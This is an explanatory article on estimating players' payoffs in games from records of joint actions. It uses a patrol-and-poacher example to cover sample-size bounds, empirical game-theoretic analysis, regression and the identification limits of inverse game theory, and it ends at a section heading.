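# Estimating Players' Payoffs from Observed Joint Actions When Outcomes Cannot Be Known in Advance

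## Payoffs that can only be learned after play

Game theory is the mathematical study of situations in which each participant's result depends partly on what the others do. An analysis normally starts from the payoffs, which are numbers that express how good every combination of choices is for every participant. In many real situations, nobody can supply those numbers beforehand. Payoff estimation instead infers them from a record of what the participants did and sometimes also what they received. Auctions, pricing and security patrols are typical applications, because analysts there often want to predict what the participants would do under different rules.

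### Games, joint actions and payoffs

A game consists of players, the actions open to each, and payoffs. A *joint action* is the combination of actions that all players take in one round. A player's *payoff function* gives that player's expected payoff for every joint action. Machine-learning papers usually call this the reward function, and *Convergence of independent adaptive learners* (Melo and Lopes, 2007) uses both names for the same thing. With two players and a handful of actions, the function fits into a small table with one cell per joint action. An *empirical payoff function* is an estimate of that table from a record of play.

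Payoffs are in units of utility, which need not be money. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* distinguishes ordinal utility, which only ranks results, from cardinal utility, in which the sizes of the numbers matter. Games with chance in them need cardinal utility because players have to weigh gambles against sure things. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed how to build a cardinal scale from a player's choices among gambles. The best result gets 1 and the worst gets 0. If the player is indifferent between a middling result and a gamble with a 70% chance of the best and a 30% chance of the worst, the middling result gets 0.7. Each player's scale has its own end points, so this procedure gives no way to compare numbers between players.

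### Why the payoffs may be unknown

Nash (1950) introduced what became game theory's central concept in *Equilibrium Points in n-Person Games*, where he assumed "a definite set of payments" for each combination of strategies. The rules of chess or poker supply these payments, but payments are much harder to specify elsewhere. In *Empirical Game Theoretic Analysis*, a survey of methods that build game models from simulation data, Wellman, Tuyls and Greenwald (2024) observe that formal specification has proved feasible only for artificial games, such as those with boards, cards and dice, or for heavily stylised versions of real situations.

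The result of a joint action may depend on weather, demand or luck, and the players may not know the odds. An action can also have consequences nobody has modelled. For example, a trading rule operates alongside other trading rules in a market with thousands of interacting parts, and running it may be the only practical way to find out what it earns. *Ranking Joint Policies in Dynamic Games using Evolutionary Dynamics* (2025) builds payoff tables from observed interactions because the space of possible actions is too large for anyone to derive the tables from simple rules.

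The remaining obstacle is that preferences are private. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, players' utility functions are not directly visible. Holt and Roth (2004), in *The Nash equilibrium*, recount that John Harsanyi shared the 1994 Nobel Prize for extending equilibrium to games in which players need not know one another's preferences or feasible choices. His extension makes it possible to analyze such games, but someone still has to find out what the preferences are.

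### A patrol and a poacher

A park has two areas, North and South. Each day a patrol picks one area to guard and a poacher picks one to hunt in, and neither knows the other's choice. If they meet, the patrol gets 5 and the poacher gets 0. If they don't meet, the patrol gets 0 and the poacher's payoff depends on the area. The South always pays the poacher 4, while the North pays 12 or 0 with equal probability.

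The expected payoff of a gamble is the average of its possible results, weighted by their probabilities. An undisturbed poacher in the North has an expected payoff of ½ × 12 + ½ × 0 = 6. The table below shows the expected payoffs, with the patrol's first in each cell.

| | Poacher North | Poacher South |
|---|---|---|
| **Patrol North** | 5, 0 | 0, 4 |
| **Patrol South** | 0, 6 | 5, 0 |

The North's expected payoff is 6, but on any single day it yields a poacher 12 or nothing. An observer who saw one good day and wrote down 12 would make the North look three times as attractive as the South. In *A Generalised Method for Empirical Game Theoretic Analysis*, Tuyls, Perolat and colleagues (2018) write R for the random reward that a joint action brings on one occasion and r for its expectation, and they study the game whose payoffs are r. An analyst knows neither r nor the probabilities behind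 it, and can only estimate r from the rewards that players received.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a closely related game. A fugitive must cross a river by one of three bridges while a hunter waits at one of them. One bridge is safe, falling rocks kill 10% of those who cross the second, and cobras kill 20% of those who cross the third. Escape is worth 1 and death 0, so a fugitive who avoids the hunter has an expected payoff of 1, 0.9 or 0.8, depending on the bridge. Here too, anyone who knows the probabilities can replace the chance outcomes with expected payoffs in the table.

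The two-area park leaves out two complications of real patrols so that every number can be checked by hand. The first is that rangers can go to the right place and still miss the snares. In the model of *Stay Ahead of Poachers* (2019), rangers get a payoff of 1 for every attack they thwart, but detection depends on how much patrol effort they spend in the area. The second is that poachers can respond to the rangers' strategy. In *Learning to Play Sequential Games versus Unknown Opponents* (2020), the rangers commit to a patrol strategy and the poachers observe it before choosing where to hunt.

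### Equilibrium and regret

A *best response* is a strategy that gives a player the highest expected payoff against the others' strategies. If the poacher always hunts in the North, the patrol's best response is to guard the North. The poacher then does better in the South, the patrol follows, and the poacher returns to the North, so no pair of fixed choices is stable.

Each player can instead use a *mixed strategy*, which gives a probability to each action. The inspector in Holt and Roth's account does this by auditing at random. Holt and Roth also interpret the probabilities as the shares of many individuals in the same role who take each action, which suits a park with many poachers. A *Nash equilibrium* is a set of strategies, one per player, in which each is a best response to the rest. Holt and Roth describe it as passing an announcement test, in which all players announce their strategies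 at once and nobody wants to reconsider. Nash proved that every game with finitely many players and actions has at least one equilibrium if mixed strategies are allowed.

In the equilibrium of the park game, both players randomise between North and South. A player does this only if both actions have the same expected payoff; otherwise the player would always choose the better one. Suppose the patrol goes North with probability p. A poacher in the North escapes when the patrol is in the South, and so expects 6(1 − p). A poacher in the South escapes when the patrol is in the North, and so expects 4p. These are equal when p = 0.6. Now suppose the poacher goes North with probability q. The patrol expects 5q in the North and 5(1 − q) in the South, which are equal when q = 0.5. The patrol therefore guards the North 60% of the time and the poacher hunts there 50% of the time. On average, the poacher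 earns 2.4 a day and the patrol earns 2.5.

The poacher visits both areas equally often, even though one is richer, because the patrol's extra attention to the richer area cancels its advantage. Each side's percentages depend only on the other side's payoffs. If the expected prize in the North doubled to 12, the patrol would go there 75% of the time and the poacher would still split the days evenly.

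Few players hit such percentages exactly, so theorists measure how far off they are by each player's *regret*, which is how much more the player would have earned with the best single alternative, given what the others did. Suppose both players choose by tossing a fair coin. The poacher can expect 3 in the North and 2 in the South, for an average of 2.5. Always hunting in the North would bring 3, so the poacher's regret is 0.5. The patrol has no regret, because it earns 2.5 whatever it does against a poacher who splits evenly. Wellman and colleagues define the regret of a set of strategies as the largest regret of any player, which is 0.5 here. They define an *approximate equilibrium* as a set of strategies in which no player can gain more than a stated amount by changing strategy alone, so the two coin-tossers are in equilibrium to within 0.5. An analyst can also calculate regret from a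 record of past rounds, by subtracting what a player received from what the best fixed action would have brought.

### Three kinds of record

Suppose an *observer*, who may be an outsider or one of the players, wants to recover a payoff table they don't know in advance. Four invented days in the park might look like this.

| Day | Patrol | Poacher | Patrol received | Poacher received |
|---|---|---|---|---|
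| 1 | North | South | 0 | 4 |
| 2 | South | North | 0 | 12 |
| 3 | North | North | 5 | 0 |
| 4 | South | North | 0 | 0 |

An observer who has every column holds a *full-payoff record* and can estimate the payoffs by grouping the days with the same joint action and averaging what each player received. Days 2 and 4 share a joint action and give the poacher 12 and 0, so the mean is 6, which happens to equal the true expected payoff. In longer records the mean usually differs from the true value. In 100 days of equilibrium play, the patrol would be in the South and the poacher in the North on about 20 days, and if 12 of those turned out well for the poacher instead of the expected 10, the average would be 7.2. More days reduce the error at a rate that statistical bounds describe. Tuyls and colleagues mention two ways to get such data, from logs of past interactions or by playing the game often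 enough. If payoffs involve no chance, as in *Learning Equilibria of Games via Payoff Queries* (2013), one observation of a joint action is enough to determine its payoffs.

A player usually sees its own payoffs but not the other players'. The patrol's *own-payoff record* shows where both parties went and what the patrol received, but not what the poacher received. *Reasonably reasoning AI agents avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably* (Kang, 2026) analyses repeated games in which the joint action is public after each round and each player privately receives a noisy payoff. The players know what kind of noise to expect, but each has to learn its own table of average payoffs. *Matrix games with bandit feedback* (2020) studies two players who see each other's actions and a noisy reward from a single unknown table.

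The patrol can average its own column just as an outsider could, and will soon find that a meeting is worth 5 to it. It can't infer the poacher's 6 and 4 from this unless it knows something about how the two players' interests relate. In a zero-sum game, where one side's gain is the other's loss, a player who knows its own payoffs also knows its opponent's, as *Complexity Theory, Game Theory, and Economics* (2018) points out. The park game is not zero-sum, because when the two miss each other the patrol gets 0 in either area, while the poacher's payoff depends on the area. The independent learners that Melo and Lopes study see even less than the patrol does. They observe only their own actions and rewards, so they never have a record of joint actions.

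The *actions-only record*, the first two columns after the date, has the least information of the three. It contains no payoffs to average, so an outsider must ask what the players could have wanted that would explain their actions. This is called inverse game theory. *Efficient Inverse Multiagent Learning* (2025) describes its basic object as a game with the payoff functions left out, together with the observed strategies. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an informal example with the river crossing. If successive fugitives use the rocky bridge less often than the hunter expected, and she takes them to be rational, she should conclude that rocks fall more often than she had thought.

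The same inference works in the park. Suppose the observer sees the patrol go North on 60% of days and assumes that the players are in equilibrium and that capture is worth 0 to the poacher. The poacher must then be indifferent between the areas, so 0.4 times the northern prize equals 0.6 times the southern prize, and the northern prize is one and a half times the southern. This ratio is correct, but prizes of 3 and 2 fit the data as well as 6 and 4 do. Barbara, Poiani and colleagues (2026) note in *Optimal Rates for Feasible Payoff Set Estimation in Games* that, without further restrictions, even a table of zeros fits.

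The whole calculation depends on the equilibrium assumption, which *Learning to Recommend in Unknown Games* (2026) describes as central to most inverse game theory. The form of this assumption varies. In *Multi-agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Zero-sum Games*, Lin, Beling and Cogill (2014) have an outside observer assume that two opponents play minimax strategies, each securing the best result it can guarantee against the other, and add prior beliefs about the likely payoffs. Full rationality may be too strong an assumption for poachers. *Machine Learning Techniques for Stackelberg Security Games* (2016), a survey, says that people who poach or fish illegally attack often and put little surveillance or effort into each attack. The frequent attacks provide plenty of data for learning how they make decisions.

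One can also learn only how opponents behave, without needing to know their payoffs. In *Learning to Play Sequential Games versus Unknown Opponents*, rangers start with no information about the poachers, get a noisy observation of the poaching location in each round, and find the best patrol strategy after about 60 rounds. Past responses are a weaker guide when the poachers' incentives change, for example because of a heavier fine, and an estimate of payoffs is then worth the additional assumptions.

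### What each record requires

Three kinds of assumption recur. *Coverage* means that the record contains the joint actions whose payoffs the observer wants to know. *Stationarity* means that payoffs, chances and behaviour stay the same while the data come in. This can fail at the river crossing, where rockfalls may become rarer as the loose rocks come down. An average over past years would then overstate the present danger. A *model of choice*, such as Nash equilibrium, links what players do to what they want.

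| Record | Coverage | Stationarity | Model of choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full-payoff | Every joint action of interest, repeatedly if outcomes are random | Payoffs and chances | None, provided that players cannot foresee the chance outcome when they act |
| Own-payoff | The same, for the observer's own payoffs | Payoffs and chances; also behaviour, if the observer infers the others' payoffs | Only for the others' payoffs |
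| Actions-only | Enough rounds to show how often each player takes each action | Payoffs, chances and behaviour | Always |

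## Simulation and repeated play when payoffs are recorded

An observer with a full-payoff record estimates each payoff by averaging, and the accuracy of the estimate depends on the number of rounds. Analysts with a simulator can generate the rounds themselves and choose which joint actions to play, an approach called *empirical game-theoretic analysis*. The same statistical methods apply to a log of real play, as long as the rounds are independent and the payoffs do not drift.

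### How analysts build an empirical game

The procedure has five steps, and analysts usually go round them several times.

1. Choose a few strategies for each player. A strategy here is often a whole program, such as a set of bidding rules, and not a single move.
2. Run the simulator many times for every joint action, meaning every combination of the chosen strategies, and record what each player receives.
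3. Average each player's payoffs for each joint action to get the empirical payoff function.
4. Solve the estimated game, usually by finding a Nash equilibrium.
5. Search for a strategy outside the table that would do better against this solution. If there is one, add it and return to step 2.

Analysts need the last step because an equilibrium among three bidding programs may no longer be an equilibrium once somebody writes a fourth. Konicki, Chakraborty and Wellman (2022), in *Exploiting Extensive-Form Structure in Empirical Game-Theoretic Analysis*, describe one possible rule, which is to stop once no player could gain more than a set amount by switching to another strategy in the full game. They add that deep reinforcement learning, in which a neural network improves by trial and error, is now the main source of new strategies. In policy-space response oracles, a framework from 2017, the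 network is trained against the solution of the current table and then added to the table as a new strategy.

*Ranking Joint Policies in Dynamic Games using Evolutionary Dynamics* is a recent example. Its players colour a graph together, and each strategy is a neural network that has learned one style of play, but each entry in the payoff table is still a plain average over simulation runs.

Wellman and colleagues trace the approach to around 2000. The earliest published case they found is in William Walsh's 2001 doctoral dissertation, which used simulation to estimate payoffs for bidding strategies in an auction that decides whether a supply chain forms and who takes part. Walsh then joined a group at IBM, and in a 2002 paper they were the first to argue openly for equilibrium analysis of games estimated by simulation. Researchers at the University of Michigan developed the method further,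 largely through work on the Trading Agent Competition, in which research teams' programs traded against one another. One of their studies helped explain why entrants in the 2003 supply-chain tournament repeatedly cut prices to ruinous levels.

Wellman and colleagues also list how an empirical game differs from the real one: the simulator is only a model, the table covers a small part of the possible strategies, and the averages contain sampling error. Running more simulations reduces only the sampling error.

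### How many plays an average needs

Suppose the observer has m plays of one joint action. Write u for a player's true expected payoff and û for the average of the m payoffs on record. If single payoffs always fall within a range of width c, Hoeffding's inequality limits the chance of a large error:

P(|û − u| ≥ e) ≤ 2 exp(−2me²/c²)

The plays have to be independent of one another, but nothing else about the distribution matters.

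A game has many payoffs, and the observer wants all of them to be accurate at once. With k payoffs, the chance that at least one estimate is off by e or more cannot exceed the sum of the separate chances, which is k times the right-hand side above. Statisticians call this a union bound or a Bonferroni correction. Setting the sum equal to an acceptable failure probability δ and solving for m gives

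m = c² ln(2k/δ) / (2e²)

Areyan Viqueria, Cousins and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Equilibria of Simulation-Based Games*, prove the bound in this form for estimated games.

In the park, payoffs run from 0 to 12, so c = 12. With four joint actions and two players, there are eight payoffs to estimate. For an error of at most 0.5 with 95% confidence, the formula gives 144 × ln(320) / 0.5, or about 1,661.3, so the observer needs 1,662 plays of each joint action. A simulator could supply them in 6,648 runs. An observer of real days has to wait for the rarest joint action. In equilibrium, this is the one that gives the poacher a payoff of 12 or 0, and it occurs on only 20% of days. Collecting 1,662 plays of it takes about 8,300 days on average, or nearly 23 years, and few parks would stay the same for that long. A careful observer would add a few hundred days in case the joint action occurs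 less often than expected.

The correction for eight payoffs accounts for some of these plays. A single payoff would need 1,063 plays, but if each of eight estimates has a 5% chance of failing, the chance that at least one fails could be as high as 40%.

Under this formula, halving the error quadruples the number of plays. Doubling the number of payoffs adds only about 200 plays per joint action in this example, because k appears inside a logarithm. The main obstacle is the number of joint actions. Ten players with two actions each have 1,024 joint actions and 10,240 payoffs, so the same accuracy takes 3,722 plays of each joint action, or 3.8 million in all.

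Tuyls and colleagues earlier used a slightly tighter correction that treats the players' payoffs as independent. Areyan Viqueria and colleagues object that payoffs are often not independent. Their example is a game in which snow raises every player's payoff and rain lowers it. The union bound still holds in this game if the weather in one round is independent of the weather in the next.

They also tried a bound based on Rademacher averages, which measure how closely the recorded payoffs can correlate with a random string of plus and minus signs. This bound covers all the errors at once, so it needs no correction for their number. At 90% confidence, however, it can be tighter than the Hoeffding bound only in games with at least 50 million payoffs.

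For games of ordinary size, accounting for how much payoffs vary is the more useful improvement. Hoeffding's inequality uses only the range, so it requires as many plays for a payoff that never changes as for one that swings between the ends of its range. Areyan Viqueira, Cousins and Greenwald (2020), in *Improved Algorithms for Learning Equilibria in Simulation-Based Games*, replace it with a bound that uses the observed variance. The bound has one term that depends on the range and shrinks as 1/m, and another that depends on the variance and shrinks more slowly, as 1/√m. If payoffs vary little within their range, it requires far fewer plays. But the bound covers all payoffs at once, so its width depends on the payoff with the greatest variance. In the park, seven of the eight payoffs never vary, but the eighth is 12 or 0 with equal probability, which is the greatest variance possible within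 that range, so the observer would need just as many plays as before.

### From accurate payoffs to approximate equilibria

Analysts usually estimate payoffs to predict what the players will do, and a short argument connects the two. Suppose every estimated payoff is within e of the true one. The expected payoff of a mixed strategy is a weighted average of entries in the payoff table, so its estimate is also within e of the true value. Now take an equilibrium of the estimated game, and suppose one player considers switching to another strategy while the others keep theirs.

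- The true payoff from switching is at most the estimated payoff from switching, plus e.
- The estimated payoff from switching is at most the estimated payoff from staying, because the strategies are in equilibrium in the estimated game.
- The estimated payoff from staying is at most the true payoff from staying, plus e.

Switching therefore raises any player's true payoff by at most 2e, so every equilibrium of the estimated game is a 2e-equilibrium of the true game.

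The same argument applies with the two games swapped, so every equilibrium of the true game is a 2e-equilibrium of the estimated game. An analyst who lists all the 2e-equilibria of the estimated game will therefore include every true equilibrium. The list may also include profiles that are not true equilibria, but no player could gain more than 4e in the true game by deviating from any of them.

If the estimated payoffs are off by at most 0.5, an equilibrium of the estimated park game leaves each side with a regret of at most 1. This bound is weak, since the two coin-tossers each have a regret of at most 0.5 without using any data. To guarantee a regret of at most 0.5, the observer must estimate the payoffs to within 0.25, which takes 6,646 plays of each joint action.

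The guarantee covers the worst case, and typical errors do less harm. Suppose the observer estimates the poacher's northern prize at 6.5 and the southern prize at 3.5, when the true values are 6 and 4, and gets everything else right. In the equilibrium of this estimated game, the patrol guards the North 65% of the time instead of 60%. The poacher still splits the days evenly and, at the true values, earns an average of 2.1 per day in the North and 2.6 in the South, or 2.35 overall. That is 0.25 less than the poacher would average by always choosing the South, so the regret is 0.25, a quarter of what the guarantee allows.

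Predicted behaviour can have a small regret and still be far from any exact equilibrium, as Vorobeychik, Wellman and Singh (2007) point out in *Learning payoff functions in infinite games*. Small changes in payoffs can also create or remove equilibria. Areyan Viqueria and colleagues therefore warn against using an estimated game to judge how bad the worst equilibrium is for the players as a group. Even when every payoff is nearly right, the estimated game's worst equilibrium may be far better or far worse than the true one.

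### Tests on games with known payoffs

Checking such guarantees requires games whose true payoffs are known. Areyan Viqueira and colleagues produced them with GAMUT, a program that generates many standard types of game. They scaled the payoffs to between −10 and 10 and added random noise of up to 2.5, 0.5 or 0.1 in either direction. Their algorithms received only the noisy payoffs, and the target confidence level was 95%.

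They first compared the two bounds on ten types of two-player game, with 60 random games of each type and between 10 and 5,120 samples per payoff. The variance-based bound gave the smaller guaranteed error for all ten types. They then tested the 2e result by computing equilibria of the true games with Gambit, a program that solves games, and measuring the regret of these equilibria in the estimated games. With 10 to 160 samples per payoff, the average of the largest regrets stayed below the theoretical limit for every type of game and level of noise.

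A further experiment tested whether the analyst can save samples by dropping poor strategies early. *Global sampling* draws the same number of samples for every payoff. *Progressive sampling with pruning* draws them in growing batches, and after each batch it stops sampling any strategy that is clearly worse than some other strategy whatever the opponents do. The batches were a quarter, a half, one and two times the number of samples that global sampling needs, so without any pruning the total would be 3.75 times as large. The table compares the totals at a target error of 0.125, averaged over 30 games of each kind and ten runs per game.

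| Type of game | Payoffs to estimate | Change in samples, Hoeffding bound | Change in samples, variance-based bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Congestion, 5 facilities | 1,922 | −46% | −53% |
| Zero-sum, 30 strategies | 1,800 | −40% | −51% |
| Random, 10 strategies | 200 | 0% | −8% |
| Random, 5 strategies | 50 | +54% | +67% |
| Congestion, 2 facilities | 18 | +118% | +118% |

Pruning saved effort in large games but wasted it in small ones, where there was little to prune. Where it produced savings, the results were also more accurate than the target required. Pruning did not help in Grab the Dollar, a game in which two players choose when to reach for a prize. Many timings in that game bring the same payoff, so few strategies are clearly worse than others.

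Even with pruning, the totals are enormous. For a zero-sum game with 30 strategies, the Hoeffding formula asks for about 158,000 samples of each of 1,800 payoffs, or 284 million in all. (The caption of the published table implies a tenth of this, apparently a slip in the units. The percentages are the same either way.)

These numbers are conservative, however. In the 2019 paper, Areyan Viqueria and colleagues ran global sampling on 200 random games and 200 congestion games, each with three players, and checked how often the promised relations between true and estimated equilibria held. They then repeated the check assuming a smaller error than the bound gives. The relations still held in nearly every run when they cut the error to five eighths of the bound, and failed more often only when they halved it and required high confidence. An analyst who can accept less than a formal guarantee could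 therefore use fewer samples. These tests covered only equilibria without randomisation. In both papers, the experimenters also designed the noise to be bounded and independent, as the theorems require. Payoffs that are usually small but very occasionally huge would be a harder test.

### Joint actions that players seldom or never choose

If a joint action has never been played, the observer has no payoffs to average and no bound on the error. The observer can then estimate its payoffs only from those of other joint actions, using a rule that relates them.

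A rule for estimating missing payoffs can fit every recorded payoff and still be badly wrong about the missing ones. Suppose a short record of the park contains no day on which both sides went North. In the record, the poacher gets 6 in the North when the patrol is in the South, 4 in the South when the patrol is in the North, and 0 when both are in the South. These payoffs exactly fit a simple rule in which the poacher's payoff is the sum of one number for the poacher's area and one for the patrol's. When the poacher is in the South, moving the patrol from South to North raises the poacher's payoff by 4. Under the rule, the same must hold when the poacher is in the North, so the missing payoff would be 6 + 4 = 10. The true value is 0, because the patrol catches the poacher. An observer who relied on the rule would expect the poacher to hunt in the North even when the patrol always guards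 it.

Symmetry is a safer rule where it applies. In a symmetric game, a player's payoff depends on its own strategy and on how many others choose each strategy, but not on which players choose them. Vorobeychik and colleagues studied a scheduling game with five players, each with 21 strategies. There are more than four million ways to assign strategies to the players, but symmetry reduces these to 53,130 distinct cases.

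#### Regression over joint actions

If actions are numbers, such as prices or bids, an analyst can fit a formula that gives the payoff for any joint action, including those that nobody has played. Vorobeychik and colleagues presented what they believed was the first study of regression for this purpose. One of their formulas, for a player who chooses s against an opponent who chooses t, is

payoff = a₀ + a₁s + a₂s² + b·s·t

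The analyst picks the four coefficients that best fit the recorded payoffs. If a₂ is negative, the player's best choice is where the slope in s is zero, so a₁ + 2a₂s + bt = 0. In a symmetric equilibrium both players choose the same number, which gives s = −a₁/(2a₂ + b). The formula needs the s·t term if a player's best choice depends on what the opponent does. Without that term, it would have the same fault as the additive rule in the park.

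The researchers first tried the method on an auction with a known solution. Two bidders each have a private value for an object, the higher bid wins, and the winner pays that bid. Each bidder's strategy is the fraction of their value to bid, and in equilibrium both bid half their value. They drew fractions at random, computed the payoffs for all pairs, fitted a formula to those payoffs, and measured the regret of the predicted equilibrium in the true game. With fewer than 20 fractions, quadratic formulas predicted better than a table of the sampled fractions alone. Formulas of the third and fourth degree did worse, apparently because they followed the sampled points too closely. Every method failed under very heavy noise, but the quadratics improved much faster than the table as the noise fell.

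The scheduling game was harder, and nobody knows its exact solution. Five programs bid for time slots in simultaneous auctions, and each program's strategy is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much it counts the price of slots it is already winning. The researchers fitted quadratics to simulations in which every program used one of five numbers between 0.8 and 1, with 300,000 samples per joint action. The fitted formula gave an equilibrium at 0.876, which was not one of the five. They then simulated this strategy and found that no program could gain more than 0.0027 by switching to another number on a grid from 0 to 1. At the equilibrium of the plain table, a program could gain 0.0238 by switching, nearly nine times as much.

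This is good evidence that regression can predict payoffs between points in the data. The predicted strategy lay between 0.85 and 0.9, which were both in the data, so the formula had only a small gap to fill. The result does not show how well the formula would predict payoffs far outside the range from 0.8 to 1. The researchers also compared methods that can predict mixed strategies. A weighted average of nearby points did best on most clean data sets, but a support vector machine, which fits a more flexible curve, did best on nearly all the noisier ones. In the auction game, the most reliable guide for choosing between formulas was the prediction error on data that the researchers had kept out of the fitting.

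#### Using the order of events

A payoff table represents each joint action as a single event, but a real round often has several stages. Many joint actions may share some of these stages, and analysts can then pool the data on them. Konicki and colleagues do this by estimating a game tree, a diagram in which each branch is a player's move or a chance event.

In their example, a player makes a move, chance produces A or B, and a second player responds. In ten simulations of one pair of strategies, A occurs six times with an average payoff of 97.5, and B occurs four times with an average of 93.5, so the average over all ten is 95.9. Ten more simulations have the same first move but a different response, and A occurs in five of them. The response comes after the chance event and cannot affect it, so all 20 simulations can be used to estimate the probability of A. That estimate is 11/20, or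 0.55, and the payoff estimate for the first pair becomes 0.55 × 97.5 + 0.45 × 93.5 = 95.7.

The gain can be much larger. Suppose that a northern day in the park is worth 12 to the poacher when a herd has arrived and 0 when it hasn't, and that the record shows which days had a herd. In 100 days of equilibrium play, the poacher is alone in the North on about 20. An average over these 20 days typically misses the true value of 6 by about 1.3. An estimate that uses all 100 days to work out how often the herd arrives typically misses by about 0.6. Konicki and colleagues prove a general result of this kind. If c combinations of strategies share the relevant part of the tree, and the analyst simulates each equally often, the guaranteed bound on the error shrinks by a factor of √c.

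They tested the method on three artificial games, starting from 25 random sets of strategies in each. The tree gave clearly smaller payoff errors than the table in all three. In the largest game, the table's errors grew as new strategies were added and the samples had to cover more combinations, but the tree's did not.

To use a tree, the analyst must know the order of moves and chance events, and the record must show how the chance events turned out. Pooling also misleads if an event depends on something the tree leaves out. For example, if the herd avoids the North when rangers are there, days with a patrol in the North understate how often the herd is there on other days. The tree also contains only the branches that somebody has reached. Data on the herd's habits can improve the estimate of a northern hunt's payoff, but if the poacher has never hunted there undisturbed, the analyst still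 doesn't know what a herd is worth.

#### Smoothness

In many games, a small change in the joint action changes the payoff only slightly. For example, one more car on a road adds a little to everyone's travel time. Sessa, Bogunovic and colleagues (2019), in *No-Regret Learning in Unknown Games with Correlated Payoffs*, use this regularity to help a player who sees its own noisy payoff and everyone's actions.

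They model the payoff function as a Gaussian process. The analyst chooses a *kernel*, a formula that gives the similarity of two joint actions on a scale up to 1. Each observed payoff changes the estimates for similar joint actions and reduces the uncertainty about them. Suppose the estimate for every joint action starts at 0 with a standard deviation of 1, and the player then observes a payoff of 2 with almost no noise. For a joint action with a similarity of 0.6, the new estimate is 1.2 and the standard deviation falls to 0.8. For one with a similarity of 0.01, the estimate is 0.02 and the standard deviation stays at almost 1. Unlike a fitted quadratic, the method therefore shows which estimates are based on little relevant data.

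The player uses these estimates to learn while playing. After each round, it takes the others' actions as given and calculates what each of its own actions might have earned, adding a margin for uncertainty that favors unfamiliar actions. It then raises the probability of the actions that score well. A player who saw only its own payoffs would have to try each action many times, and with K actions the standard bound on its total regret after T rounds grows as √(TK ln K). The new method's bound grows as √(T ln K), plus a term that depends on how complicated the payoff function is. The number of actions therefore matters much less, provided that the kernel is suitable.

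Sessa and colleagues tested this on ten random two-player games with 30 actions per player. Each game had 900 joint actions, and 200 rounds can cover fewer than a quarter of them. Even so, the method had far lower regret than a standard algorithm that uses only the player's own payoffs. But the researchers generated the payoffs from the same kernel they gave the player. A real player would have to guess how smooth the payoffs are, and a wrong guess can make false estimates look certain.

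A traffic simulation came closer to practical conditions, using a standard model of the Sioux Falls road network with 528 agents, each with up to five routes. A table of joint actions would be too large to use, but the travel time on a road depends only on its total traffic, so each agent needed to see only how busy the roads on its own routes were. The researchers let 100 agents learn for 100 rounds while the others took the shortest route. The learners had lower regret and the network was less congested than when those 100 agents used either of two other algorithms, one of which had the same information.

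Assuming that payoffs vary smoothly with actions helps little in the park example, because North and South are labels with no scale between them, and the poacher's payoff in the North drops from 6 to 0 when the patrol moves there from the South. Such sudden drops are common when one side tries to catch the other.

#### What players avoid

Low regret is also a weaker result than an accurate payoff function, because regret depends only on the actions that opponents actually took. If the opponents never take some action, a player can be completely wrong about its payoffs against that action and still have no regret. The error starts to matter when the opponents change their behaviour, and observers often want the payoffs in order to predict such changes.

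In *Provable Sample Complexity Guarantees for Learning of Continuous-Action Graphical Games*, Barik and Honorio (2020) state the need for variety as a formal condition. They study games with many players, where each player's payoff is a sum of separate effects from a few others. The observer sees noisy payoffs for a set of joint actions, which can all be equilibria, and tries to learn who affects whom. The number of observations needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of players, so going from ten players to a thousand multiplies that factor by three. This result requires the observed joint actions to vary enough to separate the effects of the players who influence a given player's payoff, which means that a certain matrix built from the observations must be invertible. The actions of players who don't influence that payoff must also not be too closely correlated with the actions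 of those who do, or the observer will confuse the two groups.

Players in a stable equilibrium can easily violate this condition. If the game has a single equilibrium without randomisation and everybody sticks to it, the record contains only one joint action, repeated. The estimate of its payoff becomes very precise, but the payoffs of the other joint actions remain unknown. Suppose the park builds a permanent ranger post in the North, and the poacher hunts only in the South from then on. After ten years, the record contains thousands of days of hunting in the South and none of hunting in an unguarded North. The park would need the payoff for such a day to predict what would happen if it closed the post.

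## What theory says joint actions alone can reveal

An observer who sees only the players' actions has no payoffs to average. A longer record brings the observed frequencies closer to the players' true probabilities, but many payoff functions may fit those probabilities equally well. To separate this problem from a shortage of data, theorists assume an unlimited record, from which the observer knows the probabilities exactly. *Identification* is the question of whether these probabilities determine the payoffs and, if not fully, what ambiguity remains.

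### The equilibrium inequalities

In a Nash equilibrium, no action that a player uses is worse than any alternative. Write P(s) for the probability that the other players choose the combination s, and u(a, s) for the player's payoff from action a against s. Then for every action a that the player sometimes takes, and every alternative b,

Σ P(s) · [u(a, s) − u(b, s)] ≥ 0

where the sum runs over all s. The observer knows P from the record, so only the payoffs are unknown, and each inequality is linear in them. Kuleshov and Schrijvers (2016), in *Inverse Game Theory*, work with inequalities of this kind for correlated equilibrium, a broader concept in which players may coordinate through a shared signal such as a traffic light. Every Nash equilibrium is also a correlated equilibrium.

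In the park, the patrol guards the North on 60% of days and the poacher uses both areas. North must therefore be at least as good as South for the poacher, and South at least as good as North, which gives an equation:

0.6 × (North, guarded) + 0.4 × (North, unguarded) = 0.6 × (South, unguarded) + 0.4 × (South, guarded)

This is one equation for four unknown payoffs. Setting all four to zero satisfies it, and so does multiplying all four payoffs in any solution by the same number, even a negative one. For example, a poacher who hopes to be caught, and to whom an undisturbed day is worth −6 in the North and −4 in the South, would be just as indifferent between the areas as the real one.

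If capture is worth 0 and the prizes are positive, the equation fixes only the ratio between the prizes, x = 1.5y, where x is the value of the northern prize and y is the value of the southern one.

Each side's percentages depend only on the other side's payoffs. The poacher's even split therefore shows that the patrol values a meeting in the North as much as one in the South, if a missed poacher is worth 0 to the patrol in either area. The split reveals nothing about the prizes, so an observer would be wrong to infer from it that the two areas are equally rich.

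Players who never vary their actions reveal less. If a permanent ranger post guards the North and the poacher always hunts in the South, the poacher's behaviour gives only the inequality that an unguarded South is at least as good for the poacher as a guarded North. A northern prize of either 6 or 600 would be consistent with this.

Records from several related games can be combined, because each game adds inequalities on the same payoffs. Kuleshov and Schrijvers give the example of drivers who use the same road network every day while different roads are closed. In the park, if a court introduces a fine of 2 for captured poachers, the patrol's equilibrium share in the North falls from 60% to 4/7, or about 57%, and the poacher's indifference now requires 3x = 4y + 2. Together with x = 1.5y, this gives x = 6 and y = 4. The known fine sets the scale of the payoffs, which was missing before.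 But the calculation is sensitive to small errors. An observer who estimated the new share at 58% would conclude that the southern prize was 6.4 instead of 4.

### Choosing among the payoffs that fit

#### A few known features

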